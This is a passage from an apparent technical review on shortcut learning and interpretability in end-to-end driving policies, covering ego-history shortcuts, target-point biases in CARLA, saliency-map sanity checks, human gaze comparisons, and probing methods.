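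De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a driving result by Dequan Wang and colleagues from the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove 54% as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

To fix this, they trained one network while randomly hiding some of its inputs, so that it learned a policy for every combination of inputs. They then let it act with different combinations and kept the combination that earned the most reward. In the hill and hopping robot tasks, a few dozen trials were enough to find the true causes and discard the previous action as an input. They needed the trials because recordings alone cannot in general separate a cause from something that always accompanies it.

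*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied the most common shortcut, known as the copycat problem, in which a policy that sees its recent history repeats its last action. This usually matches the recorded driving because people seldom change their actions within a tenth of a second. Some researchers have hidden past motion during part of training, and others have put more weight on the moments when the action changes. Neither method fully solves the problem. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), withholding a drone's last velocity command made its policy rely instead on the measured velocity, which contains much the same information.

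*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists similar failures in robot arms and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. It also mentions a rival explanation, covariate shift, in which the policy drifts into situations that the recordings don't cover. Shortcuts and covariate shift can occur together, but they have different implications for convergence. A policy that brakes for pedestrians, as people do, could still fail on an unfamiliar road, whereas one that brakes for the dashboard light has not learned the human strategy.

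### Planners without cameras

In 2023, two studies tested how well a planner could do using only ego history, the car's own recent motion. Both used nuScenes, then the usual dataset for open-loop tests, which has about 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a small network just 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a route command. The network's three-second paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's. VAD and UniAD, two prominent planners that use cameras, had errors of 0.37 and 1.03 metres. The camera-free planner's paths hit something in 0.19% of cases and VAD's in 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an impractical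 toy and attribute its good scores to flaws in the test.

A simplified test shows how this can happen. The test averages the error at one, two and three seconds for a car travelling at 10 metres per second. In 199 of 200 samples, the driver keeps a steady speed. In the remaining sample, a pedestrian steps out, and the driver brakes at 6 m/s² and stops within 8.3 metres.

| Planner | Average error, 199 ordinary samples | Error when the pedestrian steps out | Overall score |
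|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the current speed will continue | 0 m | 12.1 m | 0.06 m |
| Brakes perfectly, but misjudges its speed by 3% in ordinary driving | 0.6 m | 0 m | 0.6 m |

The planner that would have hit the pedestrian scores ten times better. Real drivers don't hold their speed exactly, and an acceleration of only 0.5 m/s² gives the first planner an error of 2.25 metres after three seconds. This is why acceleration is so useful as an input. When Zhai and colleagues added it to the position history, the error fell from 0.97 to 0.49 metres.

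The route command also revealed part of the path that the planner had to predict. By the usual convention, the command was "left" or "right" if the recorded car moved more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds. Adding the command reduced the error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still derives the commands for UniAD and two other models from the next three seconds of the true path, to match their original training.

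Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the position history came from a human driver and removed it. Their blind planner still matched VAD, with an error of 0.35 metres. Even going straight on at the current speed gave an error of only 0.83 metres, since 73.9% of the data is straight driving. They then altered VAD's inputs:

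| Change to VAD's input | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m |

With blank images, VAD could not detect a single vehicle or lane marking, yet its plans hardly got worse. The speed results are weaker evidence of a shortcut. Any planner needs to know its speed, and the error with a speed reading of zero is about twice the error with a reading of half the true speed, as one would expect if VAD simply treated the reading as correct. The cameras did help somewhat, since without them the proportion of paths that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.5% to 3.7%, and the collision rate at three seconds nearly doubled. Li and colleagues introduced the road-edge measure because the standard scores did not count these crossings.

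### Steering at the route marker

Closed-loop tests don't remove shortcuts either, as *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found in the simulator CARLA. The best policies stayed on their routes well, although they had learned only from recordings of good driving and should have drifted. Each policy received target points, map locations in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart.

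Jaeger and colleagues trained the same network with either target points or plain commands such as "turn right". It completed 84% of the average route with the points and 56% with the commands. When they forced the car out of its lane, the planned path headed for the nearest target point, which usually brought the car back to the centre. The recorded expert had always driven through these points, so steering towards them was a reliable way to predict the expert's path.

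But if the next point was around a corner, the policy cut the corner and drove into the oncoming lane. In one such case, the network had produced an accurate map of the road as a side task but didn't follow it. Jaeger and colleagues traced this to a step that averaged away the positions of things in the image. Replacing that step reduced collisions with poles and other fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and training on views from a displaced camera reduced them to 0.10.

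They also found a second hidden bias, in the policies' speed. The expert program used only four target speeds: 29, 18, 7 and 0 kilometres per hour. The policy drove at every speed in between, because it had to give one answer even when several were possible. It slowed down when approaching a green light that might change or a cyclist who might cut in. It did so because it was averaging "go" and "stop", though a passenger would probably take this for caution. The averaging still helped prevent collisions. When the researchers made the network choose the single most likely speed, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Weighting each speed by its probability reduced them to 0.83.

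### When the expert sees more than the learner

The expert in CARLA is usually a program that reads the positions of all road users directly from the simulator. A learner with cameras may not have the information that made the expert brake. If the expert stops for a child hidden behind a van, the learner's image shows only the van, so the learner can either treat the braking as random or learn to brake for vans.

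Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, rewrote the expert program that a learner imitates so that it used only what the learner could also detect. The new expert ignored road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming cars when turning, because a learner can't measure their speed exactly. It drove about as well as the old expert, but the learner trained on it scored higher. On Longest6, a set of routes about two kilometres long, the learner's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. On Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, had already found that the expert's driving style affects how well the learner drives.

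The policy was still drawn to target points after this change. It swerved towards a point in the next lane regardless of traffic, and even towards a point inside a stationary obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a single point gives too little information about the intended route, and that the network received it too late to combine it properly with the sensor data. Supplying three points at an earlier stage raised the Longest6 score to 42.1. The car also strayed from its route more often, since it no longer steered sharply back to the points.

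Human experts also have information that the learner lacks. A driver may hear a siren, or know that a school is about to let out, while the recording contains only camera images. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. Engineers can't reprogram a human driver, so they would have to add sensors or leave out examples in which the recorded data can't explain the driver's actions.

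### Ego history in newer models

Recent designs are meant to limit the influence of ego history. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) identifies two places where ego history enters a typical planner: the overhead map that the network builds from its cameras, and the final planning stage. The paper proposes a design that isolates ego history in the map and removes it from the planning stage.

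Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 still relies heavily on this shortcut. The model takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and then generates a path. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the model's paths ran into it. A simple classifier could determine from the model's internal activity, almost without error, whether an obstacle was there, so the model had detected it.

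They then removed inputs one at a time on recorded drives. Removing the ego history changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The cameras had considerably more influence on sideways motion. The written reasoning had hardly any effect on speed. When the researchers turned a stopped car broadside across the lane eight metres ahead, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased slightly, by 0.41 metres, when it should have decreased.

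A planner that braked by time to contact would respond to both its own speed and the obstacle's distance. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the distance Alpamayo planned to travel had a correlation of 0.65 with its speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. Most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb that required no braking, so these correlations alone are weak evidence that Alpamayo doesn't use time to contact. In simulation, where the obstacles did require braking, the model often braked too late.

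The failure persisted when the model was driving. In 24 simulated scenes where the car ahead stopped and Alpamayo had to brake, it slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the other car in 13. Without retraining the model, Cercola and colleagues then pushed its path generator towards stopping short of the obstacle, whose exact position they supplied. There were then no collisions, so the model could produce a safe stop.

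Other models show related weaknesses. Senna, which chooses actions such as "decelerate", chose to slow or stop 12% of the time whether or not a stopped vehicle was in the way, even though it often described the vehicle in words. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave general vision-language models a false speed for their own car, and they followed it without checking it against the images. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a benchmark on which correct answers to questions about causes had no correlation with how accurately the models planned.

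### Longer routes and rarer events

Newer benchmarks are designed to make ego history less useful, with mixed success. NAVSIM filters out the easiest recordings and simulates each four-second plan to score its safety and progress. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's camera images with stored representations of the same place from earlier drives. These could indicate where the crossings were and how busy the street usually was, but not the current traffic.

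| Input to the planner | NAVSIM v1 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Current cameras | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| No view of the scene | 72.9 | 11.6 |

All three planners also received the car's current motion. On NAVSIM, that motion often shows that the human driver has already begun to brake, and a planner that remembers the crossing can then continue braking. On Bench2Drive, the car starts from a standstill and its later motion depends on the policy's own decisions, so both clues help less. But a long test isn't enough to expose these shortcuts. On another closed-loop benchmark, with mostly straight routes, the memory planner scored 32.2 and the camera planner 36.4. Löwens and colleagues recommend adding vehicles that force the policy to react.

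Waymo has approached the problem by collecting rare events. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 clips of situations that make up less than 0.03% of Waymo's driving, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. Human raters scored alternative paths for each validation clip, and a planner scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one. Nguyen and colleagues report that a planner given only ego status scored 7.31, compared with 7.76 for their best camera model and 8.10 for the human driver. The minimum score is 4, so the planner without camera input covered about four-fifths of the range between the minimum and the human driver's score.

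The choice of frame probably explains some of this. Waymo's labellers had to pick a frame in which the car had already started to respond, so the motion history shows the start of the correct response. The route command also comes from the next ten seconds of the actual drive.

Even Bench2Drive can credit a model for steering done by the benchmark's controller. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports that the controller can override the model's planned steering angle with one aimed at the route's target point. On a set of test routes, removing this override cut UniAD's score from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52.

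### Habit and correlation in human drivers

People also rely on correlations, so doing so doesn't make a policy unlike a person. Many drivers slow down when they see brake lights ahead, before they know the reason, and Land and Tatler thought their racing driver was steering largely from memory. A planner that slows at a junction because it is usually busy behaves much like a commuter. The difference would appear when the correlation breaks, for example if a lorry is blocking a road that is normally clear. A competent driver should notice the lorry and abandon the habit, although people sometimes fail to. None of these studies tested human drivers in the same altered scenes.

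To establish that a cue is a shortcut, testers have to change the cause while keeping the cue the same, and find that the plan barely changes. Showing that the policy responds to the cue isn't enough, since a good driver also responds to speed. Testers also have to check that the policy detected the cause and could have produced the right action, because otherwise the fault may lie in its perception or in the paths it can generate. Cercola and colleagues did all of this for Alpamayo. Replacing camera images with blank ones is a cruder method, because blank images never occur in training and a policy might fall back on its speed only when its cameras fail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) makes a smaller change, erasing pedestrians from real images to see whether the plans of six released policies depend on them.

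Finally, researchers have to test the policy by having it drive, because a shortcut may do no harm or even help. Steering toward target points kept Jaeger and colleagues' policies on the road for most of their routes, and would keep doing so wherever the map was accurate and the next point was in plain view.

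## Which parts of the image move the controls

Blanking all of a planner's cameras shows whether it needs them, but not which parts of the picture it was using. A saliency map is meant to show this by shading each part of an image according to how much it affected the network's output. To produce these maps, some attribution methods trace activity through the network, some calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and some hide or move parts of the image and run the network again.

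### How Nvidia mapped PilotNet

PilotNet is a network that Nvidia trained to steer from a single camera image. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017), its designers describe a simple way to map what it responds to. Five convolutional layers turn the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly particular visual patterns appear at each position. Three further layers combine these numbers into a steering command. The saliency method works backwards through the feature maps:

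1. In each layer, average all the feature maps into one grid.
2. Enlarge the top layer's grid to the size of the grid below it.
3. Multiply the two grids together, position by position.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next grid down, and continue until it is the size of the input image.
5. Rescale the final values to run from 0 to 1.

If $A_l$ is the averaged grid of layer $l$ and $U$ stands for enlargement, each step is $M_l = A_l \times U(M_{l+1})$, starting from $M_5 = A_5$. Because the grids are multiplied, a region has to be active in every layer to stand out. The coarse grids of the upper layers select the general area, and the lower layers supply the sharp outline.

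On a marked road, the map highlighted the lane lines and the bottoms of other cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without markings it highlighted the parked cars, and elsewhere the grass at the edge of the road. PilotNet also responded to bushes lining the road and to a half-hidden construction vehicle, a type that Bojarski and colleagues believe never appeared in the training data. *VisualBackProp* (2016), the detailed report on the method, reports that on a shadowed road the network detected lane markings only between the shadows, where they were visible. The network learned only from images and steering, without labels for any of these things.

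However, the calculation leaves out the three final layers, which convert the features into a steering command. Replacing the weights in those layers with random numbers would leave the map unchanged, even if the car could no longer steer properly. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) extends the method to include the final layers. It also rescales the activity in each layer, because the original method can produce a map that looks like a blurred copy of the whole image.

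Bojarski and colleagues therefore had to check separately whether the highlighted regions affected the steering. They selected every pixel above a threshold on the map and widened the selection by 30 pixels. Then they shifted only those regions sideways and recorded the steering command. They repeated the test shifting only the background, and again shifting the whole image. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

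This is good evidence that the regions matter, though Bojarski and colleagues don't report how much of the image the widened regions covered. If those regions covered most of the road, the result is less surprising, and shifting random regions of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

The proportional response is what one would expect from a network that steers by the sideways position of the road's edges, and the robot that steered by the tangent point followed a proportional rule too. But the test moved the near edge, the far edge and any tangent point together, so it doesn't show which of them PilotNet used. Shifting one horizontal strip of the image at a time would show which part of the road PilotNet relied on, much as Land and Horwood's strips did for human drivers.

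### Removing what the network attends to

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built an attention map into the network. Their convolutional layers reduced each image to a 10 by 20 grid, with 64 numbers describing each position. The network then gave each position an attention weight, with the weights adding up to one. It multiplied each position's 64 numbers by that position's weight before calculating the steering, so a position with a weight near zero could contribute almost nothing.

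They trained and tested the network on about 16 hours of real driving from three sources. Adding attention barely reduced accuracy, if at all. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without attention. The highest attention weights fell on lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead.

A high attention weight doesn't prove that a region affected the steering. Kim and Canny compare attention to peripheral vision, which lets a driver notice that something is there before looking at it and deciding whether it matters. For example, their network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. To find the regions that affected the steering, they grouped the attended positions into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time in the input image, and measured whether the steering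 prediction got worse.

About 62% of the blobs in the raw attention maps did not affect the output on the Comma.ai recordings, nor did 58% on a set of highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre. Anyone who took the raw map as an explanation would have been wrong about more than half of the blobs.

The share of blobs that mattered may be somewhat higher, because removing one blob at a time misses those that provide the same information as another. If the left and right lane markings each provide enough information to steer by, removing either one changes little, and the test would discard both. When Kim and Canny varied a training setting that encourages the network to spread its attention, the attention maps became wider but the steering error hardly changed. Two networks can evidently drive about equally well with quite different attention maps, so a map from one network is weak evidence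 of what the task requires.

### Convincing maps from broken networks

People tend to judge saliency maps by whether they look sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be badly misleading. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, which destroyed what the networks had learned. A map that explains the network should change as this happens.

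When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers, maps based on plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same. Maps from a third group, including integrated gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although their positive and negative values were scrambled. The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some methods still produced plausible maps of the objects.

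The maps that changed least resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. This is a particular problem for driving, because an edge detector run on a road scene would highlight lane markings, the outlines of cars and the border between tarmac and grass, the same features that make a driving network's map look human-like. An edge detector would pick out both lane lines and horizontal markings, so PilotNet's lack of response to horizontal markings is more informative than its response to lane lines.

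The general warning about saliency maps is better established than the judgments of particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images used. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the correct answer, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object.

Altering the image and rerunning the network avoids some of these problems, but some of the change in steering could be a reaction to the damage done to the image. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which is about text, requires a faithful attribution's scores to predict what happens when someone changes the input, and requires the change to be of a kind found in the model's training data. PilotNet's training data presumably included no roads with a strip of lane marking cut out and pasted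 to one side, and Kim and Canny's network was not trained on images with black polygons.

### Maps for planners with six cameras

Current planners take several camera views and produce a path, so a map has to account for more than one steering angle. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested three of them, UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD, on recorded drives from nuScenes. They divided all six images into small regions and searched for a set of regions $S$ with a high value of

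$$F(S) = -\lambda_1\,\lVert \hat y(S) - \hat y \rVert + \lambda_2\,\lVert \hat y(\text{all but } S) - \hat y \rVert,$$

where $\hat y$ is the original path, $\hat y(S)$ is the path when the planner sees only $S$, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights. The first term rewards regions that are enough to reproduce the path by themselves, and the second rewards regions whose removal changes it. The first term helps with Kim and Canny's problem of backups: if one lane marking is enough to steer by, it gets credit even though removing it does nothing.

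Yang and colleagues checked their ranking by adding regions to blank images in order of importance, and by deleting them from full images in the same order. Their method needed fewer regions to recover or disrupt the original path than RISE, an older method that hides random parts of the image. A more exhaustive search did better still on most measures but took about four to five times as long. Even the faster search took three to 21 minutes per sample, too slow for a car to run while driving.

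They then tested whether the maps could help identify bad plans, on the theory that a plan based on a small part of the view is fragile. They measured how concentrated each map was across the whole scene, within each camera's view and between cameras. Given one plan that hit something and one that didn't, a score based on these measures was higher for the plan that hit something about 77% of the time. Measures of how many objects were visible and where they stood identified the riskier plan 55 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The map-based score worked about as well on scenes left out of the fitting.

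This suggests that the maps contain information about the planners, but the test was open-loop and did not account for ego history. VAD, another nuScenes planner, made nearly the same plans with blank camera images. For a planner like that, the first term of $F$ would be close to its best possible value for any region, even a patch of sky. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 makes this worse, because the map then has a bright spot even if the whole image barely matters.

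### Comparing the maps with human gaze

If policies converge on human strategies, their maps might overlap with the places where drivers look. Researchers could check this against three large gaze datasets listed in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026): DR(eye)VE, with 74 driving sequences, BDD-A, with over 1,200 videos, and DADA-2000, with 2,000 videos of accidents. But they have mostly used gaze to train networks, and measurements of overlap are hard to find for policies trained without it. *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (2021) compared Grad-CAM maps with recorded gaze, but its network predicted accidents and did not drive.

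The closest test of convergence comes from video games. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained agents on six Atari games without human examples. The researchers blurred one small area of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's internal activity changed. They compared the resulting map with a prediction of where an expert player would look. The correlation was 0.17 before training, when the networks responded mainly to conspicuous shapes, and 0.32 afterwards. During training, the correlation rose with the agents' scores.

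So learning the task made the maps more human-like, but still not very similar to people's. Maps from agents trained with different random starting points correlated at 0.92 with each other, far more than they did with people's. Errors in the gaze predictions probably lowered the correlation with people somewhat. The agents' incentives also affected what they focused on. When Guo and colleagues made rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones, an agent playing Breakout focused on the number of lives remaining, which people rarely look at.

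*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that general models and people prioritise similar places when searching a still image, though again the models were not trained on gaze. But these models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so the similarity may not come from the task alone.

### What gaze adds to a driving network

In *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents* (2019), Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues recorded 2.7 hours of gaze from people driving in virtual reality. They trained one network to predict where a driver would look, and used its predictions to mask the images given to several driving networks, which imitated an automated expert. They tested these networks by comparing their outputs with the expert's on new recordings.

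| What the driving network saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.0153 |
| Full image, dimmed away from predicted gaze | 0.0162 |
| Only the areas of predicted gaze | 0.0168 |
| Only the areas where people look on average | 0.0385 |
| Full image and predicted-gaze image together | 0.0114 |

Blacking out everything except the areas of predicted gaze increased the error only slightly, while using the same average mask for every image more than doubled it. The places where people look therefore seem to contain most of what a network needs, at least in an open-loop test. Giving the network both the original and the masked image reduced the error by 25.5%.

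Some of that gain may have come from extra information in the mask. The gaze network received sequences of images and a measure of optic flow, but the driving networks received only one image and the car's speed, so the mask could have given them information about motion. Gaze can also reveal how a person is steering. In *Can gaze control steering?*, simple steering models that received only the direction of a person's gaze followed most of the test tracks.

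More recently, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used gaze only during training. They recorded 71 minutes of human driving in CARLA, on ten tasks chosen as likely to produce causal confusion. They penalised the network both for wrong actions and for differences between its activity map and where the driver looked around that moment. Driving scores rose by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new weather and lighting. In Atari games, the average gain over ordinary imitation was 13%, or 27% when the screen also displayed the player's previous action as a possible shortcut. This suggests that gaze helps steer a network away from shortcuts in the image, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed for shortcuts that develop over time, such as repeating the last action.

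They also give examples in which the ordinary policy's map missed traffic lights or pedestrians. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, similarly observe that driving models can perform well without intuitive activity maps. They add a training penalty based on important objects instead of gaze. *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems Through Synchronized Human Behavior Data* (2024) has the network predict the driver's gaze as an extra output. *FocusDrive* (2026) uses a model that picks out relevant objects for both gaze prediction and planning.

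When designers train a map to match human gaze, the match is no longer evidence of convergence. The map may also fail to explain the network, because later layers might not use the activity that the training penalty encouraged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines a faithful attribution as one that describes what the model does, not what a person would do with the same input, so a map can look more human without becoming more faithful.

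### What people see without looking

Gaze is also an imperfect record of the information drivers use. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) notes that peripheral vision makes up more than 95% of the visual field. Experienced drivers can keep to their lane using peripheral vision alone, although they then react slowly if the car ahead brakes. So if a network's map highlights the lane edges while the driver is looking at a distant car, the network and the driver may still be using the same information.

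Guo and colleagues allow for this by adding a measure that penalises an agent for missing what people look at, but not for using other areas. They treat gaze as sufficient but not necessary evidence that something matters. In driving, gaze is not even sufficient evidence, because people can look directly at something without taking it in. Kotseruba and Tsotsos link this failure to accidents in which a driver looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it anyway.

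Nobody appears to have compared a driving policy's saliency with gaze at the tangent point, and saliency maps may be too coarse for the comparison. If the camera's field of view is 60 degrees wide, each of the 20 columns in Kim and Canny's attention grid covers about 3 degrees. Lappi and colleagues found that with a 3-degree tolerance, most glances counted as being at the tangent point could equally have been at something else.

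The rival theory, that drivers look at their future path, would be harder still to test this way. The future path often lies on plain tarmac, where a map based on visual features would highlight little. A network could also work out the path from the road's edges, and its map would then show the edges instead. A better test than measuring overlap would be to hide the tangent point, then hide an equally long piece of edge elsewhere, and compare the effects on steering.

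### Where, but not which quantity

Even a perfectly faithful map would show only where the network gets its information. If a braking policy's map highlights the car ahead, the policy might be using tau, distance or just the car's presence, since all three depend on the same pixels.

*DeepDriving* (2015) describes a network whose maps highlighted nearby cars and lane markings. The quantity it computed from them is partly known, because its designers trained it to estimate distances to those cars. PilotNet's maps also highlighted cars and lane markings, but it produced only a steering command. It received one image at a time, so it can't have been calculating tau from the growth of a car's image, but its maps would not have revealed this.

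For a policy that sees several frames, a map could reveal more if it kept the frames separate and distinguished positive from negative effects. Suppose the image of the car ahead grows from 99 pixels wide to 100 in one frame, so that tau is 100 frames. Making the later image one pixel wider cuts tau to about 50 frames, while making the earlier image half a pixel wider raises it to 200. A policy that brakes according to tau should therefore brake harder after the change to the later image and less after the change to the earlier one. A policy that uses only the car's current size should not respond to the change in the earlier image. PilotNet's method couldn't show this pattern because it averages activity and can't represent a negative effect on the output.

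A policy that brakes when the image expands at a critical rate would respond in the same two directions as one that uses tau, so distinguishing the two policies would still require a cue-conflict test.

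## What the internal features of driving networks encode

Researchers have to examine the numbers inside a network to find out which quantity it calculates, not just which part of the image it uses. One early driving network was small enough for its designer to draw those numbers.

### Hidden units as pictures

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1989. It received a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one number for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings a moment earlier. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units. Each output unit stood for a different curvature, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the curvature of the most active unit. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, the network drove a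 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

Each hidden unit computed a weighted sum of the pixels, so Pomerleau could lay out a unit's weights in the shape of the camera image and see which pattern activated it. When all the training roads had the same width, the typical unit was a template for whole roads, usually in one to three positions. When the widths varied widely, the typical unit responded to a single edge of the road. A left edge in a given place calls for different steering on a narrow road than on a wide one, so a unit for that edge supported a wide range of steering directions, and the network had to combine it with units for the right edge.

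The network's design and task were the same both times, so the variety of the training roads determined which strategy it learned. This is a problem for simple versions of the convergence argument, which predict that the task determines the strategy.

The tangent point is also on the road's edge, but nothing in the pictures suggests that ALVINN located it. Pomerleau trained the network to output the curvature that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. That distance is close to the near region, about eight metres ahead, that Neumann and Deml found for human drivers. But Pomerleau chose it, so finding a representation of that point inside the network would show only that training had worked.

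Pomerleau also checked one of the pictures against the network's driving. It showed small weights from the laser, and the van drove just as well when he replaced the laser's image with a constant one that showed no obstacles. He had also anticipated the copycat problem. The road nearly always stayed lighter or stayed darker than its surroundings for many images in a row, so the network could have predicted which it was by copying the previous answer, which it received as an input. Early in training, he set that input at random until the network had learned to get the answer from the image.

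A later version, described in Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network*, had only five hidden units and was trained on a person's driving.

### Decision trees fitted to single neurons

Drawing the weights works only for units connected directly to the pixels. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) instead described each neuron by the situations in which it was active. They let a small policy drive and recorded the car's state along with every neuron's activity. Then they fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict a neuron's activity from the state. Each route through the tree gives a rule such as "the car is right of the lane centre and pointing further right". A second model predicted the rule from the neuron's activity, so that an engineer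 could identify the current rule on a real car, where the exact state may be unknown.

In the driving experiment, networks learned lane-following from about 200,000 pairs of camera images and human controls. The researchers concentrated on two of the driving state's variables, the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. For the most readable type of network overall, the decision trees needed about four rules per neuron, each with about two conditions. One neuron in that network distinguished situations more finely when the car was right of the centre.

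A simple lane-keeping controller needs both distance and heading to avoid weaving, so it is unsurprising that neurons vary with them. The trees could also only include quantities that were among their state variables. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people choose these variables in advance and that the variables may not capture what the policy learned. The trees' rules also describe a single moment, so they can't show how a neuron responds to a sequence of events.

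The same recordings could, however, support a test of the two-point model. On a straight road, a neuron that tracked the direction of a point a distance $\ell$ ahead, $-y/\ell - \psi$, would respond to a fixed weighted sum of the car's offset $y$ and its heading angle $\psi$. For a point eight metres ahead, an offset of 0.8 metres would have the same effect as a heading angle of 0.1 radians, or about six degrees. A decision tree that splits on one variable at a time can only approximate this sum with a series of steps. Fitting the weighted sum to the neuron's activity and dividing the heading's weight by the offset's would give $\ell$. A value near eight metres would match the human near point, and at a speed of 20 metres per second, a value near 18 metres would match the far point. A match would be suggestive at best, since any stable lane-keeping rule has to combine offset and heading in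 some proportion.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Single neurons are harder to read in larger networks. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron mixes parts of many quantities and each quantity is spread over several neurons.

A linear probe looks for one quantity that the researcher has chosen. If $h$ is the list of numbers in a layer, the probe estimates the quantity $q$ as $w^\top h + b$. Training leaves the network alone and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, to minimise

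$$\sum_i \big(q_i - w^\top h_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

over many recorded scenes, where the last term discourages extreme weights. If the probe then works on new scenes, the layer contains the quantity in an easily accessible form. A similar probe can sort scenes into categories. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) fits such classifiers separately for each layer and for objects at different distances.

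A sparse autoencoder needs no chosen quantity. In the version that Gagvani and colleagues use, an encoder converts $h$ into a code $z$, and a decoder reconstructs $h$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialise. These entries are the features. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the scenes where it is most active.

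A feature intervention changes one entry of the code, for example to $z_i' = \max(0,\, z_i + \alpha s_i)$, where $s_i$ is a typical size for that feature and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The decoder converts the altered code back into activations, the rest of the network runs as usual, and the researcher compares the new plan with the old one.

A made-up example of a layer with two numbers shows how the three methods fit together. The network in this example represents three things, each as a direction: a car ahead as (0.6, 0.8), a red light as (0.8, −0.6) and a clear road as (−1, 0). Later layers set braking, in m/s², to 0.6 times the first number plus 0.3 times the second.

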